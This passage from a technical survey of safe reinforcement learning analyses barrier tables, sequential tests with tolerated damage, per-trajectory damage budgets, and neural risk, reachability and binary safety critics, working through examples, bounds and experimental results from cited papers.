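Allowing some probability of error doesn't help either. Zuo and colleagues consider rules that approve actions as having an acceptable mean cost, but approve any given unacceptable action with probability at most δ. They compare an action whose cost is always just below the threshold with one that usually costs the same but occasionally, with probability p, costs 1, which puts its mean above the threshold. The two actions produce identical records until the first high cost. The probability that a rule approves the first action within n tries is therefore at most δ/(1 − p)ⁿ.

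The same argument applies when the threshold is zero. Because p can then be arbitrarily small, the bound shrinks to δ for every n. So without a known ρ, a rule that approves unsafe actions at most 5% of the time will also approve a perfectly safe action at most 5% of the time, however long it runs.

The designer has to get ρ from another source, such as the known failure rates of components, or accept a weaker statement. After n clean tries, the designer can say with 95% confidence that the probability of a bad outcome is below about 3/n. If the agent will repeat the action m times and the chance of any damage should stay below 5%, then 3m/n must be below 0.05, which requires 60 clean tries for every planned use.

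### Avoiding violations with prior knowledge

Methods that promise few or no violations during training start the learner with more information than the damage signal. Zuo and colleagues mention several in their related work. An algorithm by Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) aims for zero violations throughout, but it needs a list of the possible next states for every state-action pair and a part of the environment known to be safe. Huang, Yang and Liang (2023) start from a known safe policy, which lets them, with high probability, keep expected total cost within a budget in every episode of exploration.

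Knowing that some state-action pairs are safe is not enough to learn whether others are. If the agent in the three-state example knows that (3, a) is safe, it can avoid damage forever by repeating a, but it learns nothing about b unless it tries it. To learn without risk, the agent needs knowledge that connects the pairs it has tested to those it hasn't, or someone else who can judge the untested pairs.

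In *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2022), Bennett, Misra and Kallus give the learner both an oracle, such as a human expert, and a set of candidate labellings, one of which they assume is correct. The learner can ask the oracle whether a state-action pair is safe without having to take the action. Each answer eliminates the candidates that disagree with it, and the learner takes only actions that all remaining candidates label safe. It asks about states where the candidates still disagree, because an answer anywhere else would eliminate none of them.

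Braking shows why this can be efficient. Suppose a car needs between 100 and 200 metres to stop, and each candidate labelling corresponds to one distance in that range. The agent can always brake at 200 metres while it asks whether 150 would be enough. Seven such questions narrow the range to less than a metre, and the car never brakes too late. In a table with no structure, any combination of labels is possible, so one pair's label gives no information about the others, and the learner has to ask about all of them.

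The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the knowledge behind it. If the car actually needs 220 metres to stop, the expert will answer "unsafe" to every question, the candidates will converge on 200, and the agent will brake too late. The expert must also judge long-run safety, because an expert who considered only the next second could honestly approve of braking far too late.

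## Allowing for noisy signals and tolerated damage

The barrier update assumes that d is 1 only when damage has occurred and that each state-action pair always has the same possible outcomes. Either assumption can fail outside a simulator. A sensor may report a collision that never happened, the table may leave out something that affects safety, or the environment may change after the agent has learned about it.

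### False alarms

One false reading for (3, a) flags the whole three-state table, because state 3 has no other safe action. In a state with several safe actions, a false alarm rules out only one of them. But if the false flag falls on the last unflagged action in a state, every pair that leads to that state gets flagged too, even if all later readings are correct.

Suppose a robot travels through a corridor of ten cells with a drop on either side, and has correctly flagged every action except "forward". A false alarm then flags "forward" in the tenth cell, which leaves that cell with no unflagged action. On the next trip the robot reaches the tenth cell and flags "forward" in the ninth, on the trip after that it flags "forward" in the eighth, and so on. Ten trips after the false alarm, the robot has flagged every step through the corridor, including the step into it, without suffering any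 damage.

If each harmless step causes a false alarm with probability f, a safe pair is flagged after 1/f tries on average. With f = 0.001, the corridor gets its first false flag after about 100 trips. Since no update removes a flag, an agent that keeps acting eventually loses every safe pair it uses.

A sensor that sometimes misses damage does much less harm than one that raises false alarms. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes a noisy event detector by its sensitivity, the probability that it reports an event that occurred, and its specificity, the probability that it reports nothing when the event did not occur. With a sensitivity of 0.5 and perfect specificity, the agent needs on average twice as many tries to flag a pair that directly causes damage, and suffers two damage events from it instead of one, but the final table is still correct.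 With any specificity below 1, the table gets worse the longer the agent acts.

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that current safety monitors for AI agents frequently raise false alarms, and proposes ranking alarms so that reviewers see the likeliest false ones first. When reviewers could check only 5% of the alarms, this ranking recovered a third more false alarms than PULDA, an earlier method. A barrier table could make use of such reviews if the agent stored its transitions. The agent would have to correct the false reading and rebuild the table from the stored transitions, because deleting only the false flag would leave the flags that it caused further back.

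Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tested false alarms on agents that use a large language model instead of a table. The model planned a route through a small grid, received one bit per step that marked dangerous actions, and then wrote rules for its next attempts. When half of all harmless steps also produced a warning, the average safety score over five environments fell by 15%. The score did not fall in two environments, but it fell by 59% in another. At a false-alarm rate of only 5%, one environment's score dropped to −0.5 times its normal value, so the average was at most 0.7 times normal, worse than at 50%. Gallego suggests that a few false warnings mislead the model without leading it to discount the signal. The result could also be due to chance, since each setting used only three random seeds.

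One rule the model wrote was to call an action dangerous only after warnings in at least two episodes for the same action at the same position. If a harmless action occurs once in each of three episodes, the probability that it gets two or more warnings is about 0.7% at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 50% at a false-alarm rate of 50%. If the agent keeps repeating a harmless action, the number of false warnings eventually exceeds any fixed limit, so the limit has to rise with the number of tries.

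### Hidden variables and changing environments

Castellano and colleagues note that the barrier update assumes stationarity, meaning that what the agent learned from past transitions still holds. A variable missing from the state can violate this assumption even when every reading of d is correct.

Suppose a warehouse floor is either wet or dry for a whole day, and the robot's table does not record which. Turning left at a junction leads to a ramp, but a gate blocks that turn on wet days. The ramp's only exit is dangerous when wet. If the robot starts a wet day on the ramp and slips, it flags the exit. On a later dry day it turns left, arrives on the ramp and flags the left turn as well, because the only exit is already flagged. Yet the left turn never leads to damage, because the ramp is dry whenever the turn is open. The left turn is flagged by mistake because the table combines two transitions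 that can't occur on the same day.

If the floor were instead wet or dry at random on each step, independently of the past, the flags would be correct, because the wetness would be part of the randomness in each transition.

Hidden variables can also conceal danger. For example, a motor might overheat when the agent takes the same action ten times in a row. An agent that picks at random between two actions has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing a given action on ten consecutive steps, so it may finish a short training period without damage. A policy that always repeats that action would then overheat the motor on the tenth step. Adding the motor's temperature to the state would solve the problem. If there is no thermometer, the state can include the agent's last ten actions, but with two actions this makes the table 1,024 times as large.

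In a changing environment, the barrier table can adapt to new dangers but not to the removal of old ones. It flags a pair when that pair first causes damage, and the flag remains even if the pair later becomes safe. Because the agent avoids flagged pairs, it never discovers the change.

For example, suppose a repair stops action a in state 2 from leading to state 1. State 2 and (3, b) are now safe, but their flags remain. If the designer clears only the flag on (3, b), the next try leads to state 2, where both actions are still flagged, so (3, b) is flagged again. The designer must also clear (2, a) and discard any stored transitions from before the repair. Clearing the whole table at regular intervals avoids the need to work out which flags are out of date, but the agent then has to rediscover the remaining dangers, which can cause up to one damage event per directly damaging pair after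 each reset.

### A test that tolerates some damage

One way to deal with false alarms is to stop rejecting actions at the first sign of damage, as Castellano and colleagues proposed for single actions in 2020. The designer chooses a tolerated damage rate μ, and an action is unacceptable if its true rate μ_a is above μ. The designer also chooses a slack ε and an error tolerance α. Actions with a true rate of at most μ − ε are clearly acceptable, and α is the maximum allowed probability of ever rejecting one of them.

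The method is a one-sided version of the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After n tries with k damage events, it compares how probable the record would be at a damage rate of μ with how probable it would be at μ − ε. The logarithm of this ratio is the action's score:

Λ = k log( μ/(μ − ε) ) + (n − k) log( (1 − μ)/(1 − μ + ε) )

The learner drops an action as soon as its Λ reaches log(1/α). The test is one-sided because it never classifies an action as acceptable. An action stays available as long as its Λ is below the threshold.

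With μ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and α = 0.05, each damage event adds 0.693 to the score, each clean try subtracts 0.054, and the limit is about 3.00, so about thirteen clean tries cancel one damage event. Writing the limit in terms of k gives the following requirements.

| Tries so far | Damage events needed to reject | Share of tries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 50 | 8 | 16% |
| 100 | 12 | 12% |
| 500 | 41 | 8.2% |
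| 1,000 | 77 | 7.7% |

The share falls towards 7.2%, between the two rates the test compares. The score of an action with a 10% damage rate must eventually cross the limit, while the score of an action with a 5% rate tends to drift away from it.

The guarantee for good actions holds because the limit is set so that every record leading to rejection is at least 1/α times as probable at damage rate μ as at rate μ − ε. The probabilities of all such records add up to at most 1 at rate μ, so they add up to at most α at rate μ − ε. The chance that an action with damage rate μ − ε is ever rejected is therefore at most α, however many times the learner tries it. Rejection is even less likely at lower damage rates.

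For bad actions, Castellano and colleagues bound the expected number of tries before rejection by

1 + log(1/α) / kl(μ, μ − ε)

where kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here equals the average gain in score per try when the true rate is μ. In the example it is 0.1 × 0.693 − 0.9 × 0.054 ≈ 0.0207, so the formula gives about 146 tries.

However, the bound of 146 is slightly too low, because the proof wrongly assumes that the try that ends the test adds only an average amount to the score. The test can end only on a damage event, which adds 0.693. Correcting this raises the bound to about 179. For an action whose damage rate is exactly 0.1, the true average is roughly 160. Actions with higher rates fail sooner, and one with a rate of 0.2 lasts at most 39 tries on average.

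These figures are much higher than for the zero-tolerance rule, which drops an action with a damage rate of 0.1 after one damage event, or ten tries on average. The test allows about 16 damage events before it rejects the same action. Reducing the slack ε from 0.05 to 0.02 raises the corrected bound from 179 tries to about 1,270, while cutting the error tolerance α from 5% to 0.5% adds only about 110 tries. If ε approaches μ, so that only flawless actions count as clearly acceptable, a single damage event adds an unlimited amount to the score and the test becomes the zero-tolerance rule.

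To protect against false alarms, the designer can set μ − ε at or above the false-alarm rate. If 5% of harmless tries produce an alarm, the settings in the example keep each harmless action with a probability of at least 95%. But an action that causes damage on 1% of tries produces an alarm on about 6%, which is too few to guarantee rejection. An action's alarm rate exceeds the tolerated 10% only if the action causes damage on more than about 5.3% of tries. With such a sensor, an agent cannot reliably distinguish rare damage from false alarms, so it cannot enforce the strict constraint of zero damage.

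The test assumes that each action's damage rate is fixed, so it doesn't solve the problems of hidden variables or change. A long clean record even makes it slower to react. After 1,000 clean tries, the score in the example is about −54, and if the action then started to cause damage every time, the test would reject it only at the 83rd damage event. Resetting the score to zero whenever it becomes negative, as in a standard quality-control method called CUSUM, would lead to rejection at the fifth. However, α would no longer bound the probability of false rejection over the action's whole future.

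### One thousand actions

Castellano and colleagues simulated the test with 1,000 actions whose damage rates were drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.2. With a tolerance of 0.1, about half the actions were unacceptable. The learner picked uniformly among the actions it had not dropped. The researchers averaged 16 runs for each combination of α and ε.

Larger values of either parameter reduced exposure, because the learner needed fewer tries to reject the bad actions. They also caused it to discard more of the good ones. Exposure and the number of good actions both stopped changing once the learner had rejected all the bad actions. In the 2020 version of the experiment, with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the formula for expected tries gives about 112. Castellano and colleagues found that most bad actions lasted fewer tries than this. Direct calculation suggests an average of roughly 50, because most of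 these actions had damage rates well above 0.1. A few lasted much longer than 112 tries, which is consistent with the formula because it bounds only the average.

The guarantee for good actions doesn't cover every action within the tolerance of 0.1. With ε = 0.05, it covers only the 250 or so actions with damage rates up to 0.05, and the learner loses at most a tenth of these on average when α = 0.1. Another 250 have rates between 0.05 and 0.1 and are not covered. The learner eventually drops about 140 of them, those with rates above 0.072, because their scores rise on average. The zero-tolerance rule, however, would eventually drop all 1,000 actions, because none has a damage rate of exactly zero.

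### From single actions to sequences

An agent in an environment with many states can run this test separately on each state-action pair to estimate whether the pair's immediate damage rate is acceptable. The guarantee for each test still holds if the damage readings for the pair are independent and have a fixed rate. Extending the test to later damage is harder.

A tolerated rate of damage per step can add up to a high risk per trajectory, as can a limit on each pair's q. The agent could also treat arrival in a fully flagged state as damage, as the barrier update does, but a tolerance then lets serious danger go unflagged. In the three-state example, a test with μ = 0.1 would reject (2, a), which leads to state 1 with probability 0.2. If that probability were 0.04, the test would probably keep the pair.

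False rejections also matter more in a sequence, where each one can close off earlier states, as in the corridor, while with single actions it removes only one option. The designer can make any false rejection unlikely by dividing α among all the pairs. For the simulated robot's 28,224 pairs and a total error of 5%, this raises the limit on the score from 3.0 to 13.2 and the bound on the expected number of tries for a bad pair from 179 to about 675. The increase is modest for so many pairs, although some of them may be hard to reach 675 times.

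A clean transition can turn into a bad one when the agent adds flags. This more basic problem also affected the stopping rule. The agent can recalculate the scores from stored transitions, but the guarantee assumes a fixed definition of bad outcomes, and here the definition depends on the results of other tests. Castellano and colleagues prove their results only for single actions. For sequences, they tolerate a fixed number of damage events instead of a rate.

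### A damage budget for each trajectory

A damage budget Δ is the largest number of damage events that a trajectory may contain. The constraint still holds with probability one, so even an unlikely trajectory may not exceed the budget. With Δ = 0, this is the strict constraint from before.

A policy that depends only on the current state can't make full use of a damage budget. Castellano and colleagues show this with the toy problem described earlier, in which going left brings one unit of reward and one of damage and going right ends the episode. The best policy goes left Δ times and then right. But the state is the same every time, so a policy without memory must go left with the same probability on every step. If that probability is one half and Δ is 5, the policy has a 1 in 64 chance of going left six times in a row, which breaks the constraint. Any other positive probability also leaves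 some chance of breaking it, so the only permitted policy without memory always goes right and gets no reward.

In a second version of the problem, going left causes damage with probability 0.6. The best policy goes left until it has used up its damage budget Δ. With Δ = 5, it earns at least 5 on every run and 5/0.6 ≈ 8.3 on average, although, according to a caption in the paper, its returns cluster around 10. A policy that only limits expected damage to 5 has the same average return, but the standard deviation of its returns is about 8.8 instead of 2.4.

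The agent can respect the budget by adding the remaining budget k to the state, without remembering its whole history. The budget starts at Δ and falls by one with each damage event. A new damage signal is 1 only when damage occurs with k = 0. The problem then has the same form as the zero-tolerance problem, so the agent can apply the barrier update to triples (s, k, a). Castellano and colleagues prove that policies based on the state and the remaining budget can match the return of any permitted policy that uses the full history.

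The table now has Δ + 1 times as many entries, but most of the extra ones are redundant because an action that is safe with one budget is also safe with any larger budget. The agent therefore needs to store only one number per pair, the minimal budget k*(s, a), which is the smallest budget that allows it to take a in s and then stay within budget for certain. With a budget of k, it may take any action for which k*(s, a) is at most k. If every action in a starting state has a minimal budget above Δ, no policy can meet the constraint from that state.

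The minimal budget satisfies the recursion

k*(s, a) = max over possible s′ of [ 1_d(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k*(s′, a′) ]

where 1_d(s, a, s′) is 1 if damage can occur on that transition and 0 otherwise. As in the barrier equation, the agent chooses its next action but has to prepare for the worst possible outcome.

Suppose damage in state 1 of the running example now sends the agent to state 3 for repair, while a harmless step still leaves it in state 1. Starting from zeros and applying the recursion to every pair in each round gives the following table.

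| Pair | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, a) and (1, b) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, a) and (2, b) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (3, a) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, b) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Further rounds change nothing. An agent in state 3 with a budget of 1 may therefore take b and keep moving between states 3 and 2 until it suffers damage. After that it must stay in state 3. If b earns a reward, as in the earlier example, each unit of budget allows five uses of b on average.

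This procedure converges to k* when it starts from zeros, but it may never finish if no finite budget is enough. For example, if damage left the agent in state 1 instead of sending it for repair, the entries for that state would rise by one in every round. In practice, one can stop counting at Δ + 1, because any value above Δ means that the action needs a larger budget than the agent has. Each entry can then rise at most Δ + 1 times, so the calculation must finish.

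### Learning the minimal budget

The recursion needs to know which outcomes are possible but not how probable they are. Castellano and colleagues therefore use an approximate model that only has to be consistent, meaning that it assigns a positive probability to exactly the same combinations of next state and damage as the true environment. A consistent model could estimate a probability of 0.001 as 0.5 and still give the right k*. With generative access, the agent can build one by sampling every pair N times and recording what happens. If every possible outcome has a probability of at least ρ, the model is consistent with probability at least 1 − δ when

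N ≥ (1/ρ) log( 2|S|²|A| / δ )

The logarithm contains |S|² because the agent has to see every possible outcome of every pair, and each pair can lead to as many as |S| states, with or without damage. For the three-state example with ρ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, N is 33, or 198 samples in total. For the robot's table with ρ = 0.2 and 99% confidence, N is 119. The stopping rule for the barrier table needed fewer tries for the same confidence, 67 clean ones for each unflagged pair, because one bad outcome is enough to flag an unsafe pair.

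The sample bound does not depend on Δ, since the remaining budget does not affect how the environment behaves. Once the agent has a consistent model, it can calculate k* for any budget without collecting more data.

A model isn't strictly necessary. An observed transition from s to s′ with signal d proves that the pair needs a budget of at least d plus the smallest entry in s′. The agent can therefore start from zeros and apply

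k(s, a) ← max( k(s, a), d + min over a′ of k(s′, a′) )

after each transition. By the same reasoning as for the barrier table, no entry ever rises above its true value if the signal is correct. With Δ = 0 and entries capped at 1, this is the barrier update with 1 in place of −∞.

A budget doesn't protect the table against false alarms. If a faulty sensor reports damage once while the agent repeats a in state 3, the model will treat damage as possible on every repetition. The recursion for (3, a) then adds one in each round until no budget is enough for any of the six pairs. The designer has to remove the false readings first, for example by requiring repeated evidence before the model marks damage as possible. After learning, each false alarm wastes a unit of budget. A missed damage event is worse at this stage, because the agent then overestimates its remaining budget.

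Counting whole damage events keeps the calculation small, because the remaining budget has only Δ + 1 possible values. If costs can be any size, the number of possible totals can double with every step, as it does when an agent can choose whether to incur costs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies agents that must stay within a budget at every moment when costs can be any size. It proves that even finding a policy with a nearly optimal return is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is efficient in all cases. If the designer accepts slightly exceeding the budget and costs are not too large, the paper's polynomial-time algorithms can find policies that earn at least the optimal return and go over the budget by no more than a chosen amount or percentage.

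## Training a neural safety critic for continuous states

A table needs a finite list of states, but a robot's position, speed and joint angles vary continuously. If every exact state had its own row, the agent would almost never visit the same row twice, so it could not trace harm back through earlier rows. Dividing the states into cells works for a robot on a flat floor, but each extra variable multiplies the number of cells. A humanoid robot with 29 joints has 58 joint angles and speeds, so even with only two values for each, the table would need about 3 × 10¹⁷ cells.

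The usual alternative to a table is a safety critic, a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs a score for how likely the pair is to lead to failure. Training the network on one pair also changes its output for similar pairs. This generalisation lets the agent learn from a single crash that a whole stretch of wall is dangerous, but it also undermines the guarantees for tables, which relied on each update changing only one entry.

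### What generalisation breaks

A network can lose a flag that a barrier table would keep permanently, because correcting one pair's score also changes the scores of similar pairs. Suppose the network scores an unsafe pair at 0.6 and a similar, safe pair at 0.5, and any correction to the safe pair's score moves the unsafe pair's score by 80% as much. Correcting the safe pair's score to 0 then lowers the unsafe pair's score to 0.2. If the agent avoids pairs that score above 0.5, it now treats the unsafe pair as safe, despite having no new evidence about that pair.

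The critic's errors can also feed into its training targets because, as in Q-learning, the target for a pair depends on the critic's output in the next state. The proof that the barrier update never flags a safe pair relies on every flag coming from an observed transition, but a network can raise the score of a pair that the agent has never tried. If it does this for every action in a safe state, each transition into that state gives the preceding pair a false "unsafe" target. The error then spreads backwards as the false alarm did in the corridor, even without a faulty sensor.

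Scores that are too low also spread. Many critics use the smallest score in the next state, and the smallest of several noisy scores is usually an underestimate. If five actions in that state all have a true score of 0.2 and independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the smallest estimate averages about 0.08. An action that leads to that state would then usually be allowed under a threshold of 0.1.

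Most methods compute targets with a target network, a copy of the critic that changes more slowly. This delays the feedback but doesn't remove it.

### Risk critics

A risk critic learns from a binary failure signal and estimates a discounted probability of failure. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, and Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, use the same equation. Let i(s) be 1 if s is itself a failure state, such as one in which the robot has fallen, and 0 otherwise. Failure ends the episode, and

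Q(s, a) = i(s) + (1 − i(s)) γ E[ Q(s′, a′) ]

where a′ is the action that the agent's current policy takes in s′. Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides over stored transitions. With γ = 1, Q would be the failure probability q^π described earlier, which assumes that the agent continues with its current policy rather than the safest one.

One advantage of following the current policy is that the score includes risks the agent will take repeatedly. In the three-state example, if damage counts as arrival in a failure state and γ is 0.9, Q(3, b) is about 0.38 when the agent alternates between b in state 3 and a in state 2. It would be 0.13 if the agent took b once and behaved carefully from then on.

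The disadvantage is that a safe action can get a high score if the policy often chooses unsafe actions afterwards. If the agent chooses at random in every state, the safe pair (3, a) gets a score of 0.46, and a threshold of 0.1 would rule it out. Srinivasan and colleagues address this by training the critic on recent trajectories from a policy that already avoids high-scoring actions, rather than on the agent's whole history. They also have the agent choose actions that score just below the threshold during the first phase of training, to learn where the boundary lies. In later use, if no action scores below the threshold, the agent takes the one with the lowest score. In state 3 of the example this is a, and the score of (3, a) would fall towards zero as the agent kept choosing it.

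Srinivasan and colleagues prove that this filter keeps the discounted probability of failure below the threshold, under four assumptions:

- the critic is exact for every pair the agent has experienced;
- every transition into a failure state has probability zero or a probability above the threshold;
- the training data cover everything the agent will meet later;
- every state that is not a failure has an action that can lead to another such state.

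They state that their experiments don't rely on these assumptions. The last assumption is also too weak for the proof. State 1 satisfies it because half of all tries there cause no damage, yet the agent is certain to fail eventually. Both actions in state 1 have a score of about 0.82, so neither can keep the risk below 0.1.

In the experiments, the agent first learned an easier task in which failures were acceptable, then used the critic while learning a harder one. A simulated four-legged robot fell about 5% of the time while learning to run faster, and about three times as often without the critic. In a task where a robot hand had to rotate a cube, the critic led to the fewest drops, but the agent without it performed better.

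Thananjeyan and colleagues instead pretrain the critic on recorded violations. For navigation, they steered the agent towards the nearest obstacle to collect collisions. In a task where a robot had to lift one block without toppling others, 1,000 recorded transitions were enough for good performance, though the main experiments used 20,000. Skipping this pretraining did far more harm than freezing the critic afterwards.

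Thananjeyan and colleagues' method switches to a separate recovery policy when the safety critic's score is too high. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. They find this encouraging because a designer could call a human supervisor when the recovery policy takes over. However, the same pattern would appear if the warning came too late for anyone to prevent the failure.

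Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, make the critic more cautious by changing its training loss. They add the term

α ( average Q over actions in the data − average Q over actions the policy would choose )

Minimising this term lowers the scores of actions that are common in the data and raises the scores of actions that the policy favours. If the critic could fit every pair separately, each score would settle at

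Q(s, a) = target + α ( π(a | s) / β(a | s) − 1 )

where β(a | s) is the action's share of the data in state s. With α = 0.1, an action that the policy chooses half the time but that makes up only a tenth of the data gets an extra 0.4. With those two shares reversed, the score falls by 0.08. The critic therefore overestimates risk on average over the policy's choices, but it can still underestimate the risk of a particular action.

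Bharadhwaj and colleagues also bound the probability of failure after each policy update. One term in the bound is √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)², where δ limits how much the policy may change and ε_C is the largest average difference in risk, in any state, between the new policy and the old one. With γ = 0.99, ε_C = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this term is about 140. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the bound then gives no information unless the critic overestimates risk by enough to cancel the term. In five simulated robot tasks, their method reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods.

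### What discounting buys and what it costs

When γ is below 1, applying the risk equation is a contraction, as in ordinary Q-learning, so the equation has only one solution. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) proves this for a more general equation of the same type.

This removes the spurious fixed point that labels everything unsafe. For an agent that always takes a in state 3, the equation for (3, a) becomes x = γx, which holds only when x = 0. A wrong initial score shrinks by a factor of γ each time the equation is applied. For a network this is only approximate, because each training step fits the equation imperfectly and can add new errors.

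The cost is that distant failures count for less. If failure is certain but N steps away, its score is γᴺ.

| γ | Score for certain failure 50 steps away | Furthest certain failure that scores at least 0.1 | Applications needed to shrink an error to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 21 steps | 44 |
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 229 steps | 459 |
| 0.999 | 0.95 | 2,301 steps | 4,603 |
| 0.9999 | 0.995 | 23,024 steps | 46,050 |

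With γ = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.1, the critic approves an action that is certain to end in failure 50 steps later. For a robot that makes 50 decisions per second, that failure is one second away. Raising γ to 0.99 fixes this case, but not the case of the car described earlier. If the car starts to brake one metre too late from 100 miles an hour, it hits the wall after about 5.1 seconds, or 254 steps at the same rate. The score when braking became too late is about 0.08, which is below the threshold, so the critic would approve that action too.

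Lowering the threshold creates a different problem, because the score mixes the probability of failure with its timing. With γ = 0.9, the threshold must be about 0.005 to catch a failure that is certain to happen 50 steps later. The critic would then reject any action with a 0.6% chance of failing on the next step, and ordinary errors in its output could be larger than the threshold.

In theory, a threshold of zero would avoid the problem. Discounting makes positive scores smaller but never zero, so the exact score is still zero only if the policy has no chance of failing. But a network can't reliably separate 0 from 0.005, so designers use a positive threshold. An approved action can then lead to a state where every action scores above the threshold. With γ = 0.9, for example, this can happen after an approved action that makes failure certain in 22 steps.

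### Reachability critics

A reachability critic learns from a signed distance to failure. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, use a harm value h(s) that is positive inside the failure region and zero or negative elsewhere. For a robot near a person, h could be the depth to which any part of the robot enters a protected area, with negative values for the remaining clearance. In a deterministic environment, the best achievable peak harm satisfies

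Q(s, a) = max { h(s), min over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }

A state-action pair is safe if Q is at most zero, because some choice of later actions then keeps h from ever becoming positive. The critic can learn from near misses as well as failures, since h also varies outside the failure region.

Like the barrier equation, this one has several solutions. The standard remedy, which Zhang and colleagues credit to a 2019 paper by Fisac and co-authors, is to average the peak with the present value:

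Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max { h(s), min over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }

Discounting makes the equation a contraction, but it can move the boundary between safe and unsafe even when the threshold is zero. If an agent has only the binary signal and sets h to 1 in failure states and −1 everywhere else, a state where failure is certain in N steps scores 2γᴺ − 1. With γ = 0.9, this score is negative from seven steps onwards, so a perfectly trained critic labels certain failure seven steps away as safe. With γ = 0.99, the score is negative from 69 steps onwards. Discounting never changes the sign of a risk critic's score, but here the negative values from the harmless steps before a failure can outweigh the failure's positive value.

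A designer can raise γ towards 1 during training, or require a margin below zero. Castellano and colleagues object that such margins are hard to choose and that they restrict exploration by ruling out safe actions.

### A binary critic without a discount

Castellano and colleagues (2024) keep the original equation and deal with its extra solutions in another way. Their critic b(s, a) takes only the values 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe, and satisfies

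b(s, a) = i(s) + (1 − i(s)) min over a′ of b(s′, a′)

They assume that each action has one definite outcome and that the agent has a finite number of actions. The state can be continuous.

Let C be the set of states in which a solution labels at least one action safe. By the theorem mentioned earlier, if C is not empty, the agent can stay in it forever without failing, and no trajectory can enter it from outside. By the same theorem, any policy that avoids the state-action pairs labelled 1 (unsafe) keeps the agent in C.

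If b(s, a) is 0, the equation implies that s is not a failure state and that the next state has at least one action labelled 0, so the next state is also in C. Repeating this argument shows that an agent taking only actions labelled 0 never leaves C. Conversely, if an action in a non-failure state leads into C, the equation labels that action 0, so the state was already in C. An exact solution therefore can't lead the agent into a state with no approved action, although a discounted critic with a threshold can.

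To find such a solution, they train a network with three nested loops:

1. The outer loop runs episodes, choosing at random among actions that the network labels safe, and stores the transitions.
2. The middle loop applies the right-hand side of the equation to every stored transition, using the network's current output for the next state. It puts the transitions with a result of at least 0.5 in a set of unsafe examples, and adds a fixed set of pairs that the designer knows to be safe.
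3. The inner loop trains the network until it labels all these examples correctly.

Training the network can change the labels, so the method recomputes them afterward and retrains if the network now gets any wrong. If training on one pair removes the unsafe flag from a stored pair, the next check detects the mismatch. Castellano and colleagues don't prove that the loops always finish.

The known safe pairs are essential because all the other training examples have the label 1. Without them, a network that always outputs 1 would fit the data perfectly, and recomputing the labels would give 1 again. The safe pairs can be taken from near a resting position or from trajectories of a controller that the designer already trusts.

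Because of the same construction, the consistency check misses most safe pairs that the network labels unsafe, although it catches unsafe pairs in the data that the network labels safe. If the network wrongly labels a pair unsafe but the next state has a safe action, the recomputed label is 0. The transition is then not among the unsafe examples, so the check doesn't detect the error unless the pair is in the known safe set. If the network makes this error for every action in a state, the error can also spread to the pairs that lead to that state.

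### The pendulum comparison

Castellano and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum that the agent had to keep from falling past the horizontal. The agent could apply one of five torques. The known safe pairs formed a small grid around the upright position. Episodes began in safe states and lasted up to 200 steps, and the researchers trained the network after every ten episodes.

They compared it with a reachability critic that used the discounted equation with γ = 0.9999 and received the angular distance to failure. Both networks had two hidden layers of 256 units, and the researchers averaged the results over five runs. The binary critic had significantly fewer failures during training. Afterwards, its safety rate was perfect according to the text and "almost perfect" according to a caption. The reachability critic reached a 100% safety rate only with the strictest thresholds,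 which left the agent fewer actions to choose from. The paper graphs these results but doesn't state the failure counts.

The comparison supports the method as a whole, but it is weak evidence against discounting. With γ = 0.9999, a failure 200 steps away keeps 98% of its weight, so discounting can directly mislabel only pairs close to the boundary. A policy that chooses randomly among approved actions may reach that boundary often, in which case even a thin strip of errors would do significant harm. But the two methods also differed in their signal, training loss, exploration schedule and use of known safe pairs, any of which could explain part of the result.

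### Safe but incomplete solutions

A solution to the binary equation can label a whole safe region unsafe, even if every pair it labels safe is in fact safe. For example, a robot may start in either of two rooms with no door between them. Each room has a drop at one side, which the robot can avoid forever by standing still. One solution labels the safe actions in both rooms correctly, but another does so only in the first room and labels every action in the second unsafe.

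The second solution satisfies the equation for the same reason that the table labeling everything unsafe does. A robot that starts in the first room is unaffected, but one that starts in the second room has no approved action, even though standing still is safe.

If the known safe pairs all come from the first room, they don't rule out this solution, so the designer needs at least one known safe pair in each separate region. A table that starts at zero doesn't have this problem, but a network has no equivalent starting point, because training on the first examples changes its output everywhere.

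Now suppose the robot can go down a step from the upper room to the lower room but can't go back up. A solution may label only the upper room safe, in which case it labels going down the step unsafe. But it can't label only the lower room safe, because going down the step would then lead to a safe state, so the upper room would also have a safe action. A known safe pair in the lower room therefore rules out all solutions that don't label both rooms safe.

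All this holds for exact solutions, but the training loop checks the equation only at stored transitions, and the network may still be wrong between them. The agent also keeps only its latest 50,000 transitions, so it can lose evidence of dangers it encountered earlier. Data from a learned model, which a later section covers, could fill some of these gaps.

The theorem does not apply when outcomes are random. The training loop might still be useful, because it stores a transition as an example only when the result is unsafe, so safe outcomes would not cancel an unsafe one, much as in the barrier update. The requirement for a finite set of actions is a more practical limitation. With five torques, the network can output five scores and the algorithm can take the smallest, but a humanoid that controls 29 joints has far too many combinations to list.

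### A critic for a humanoid robot

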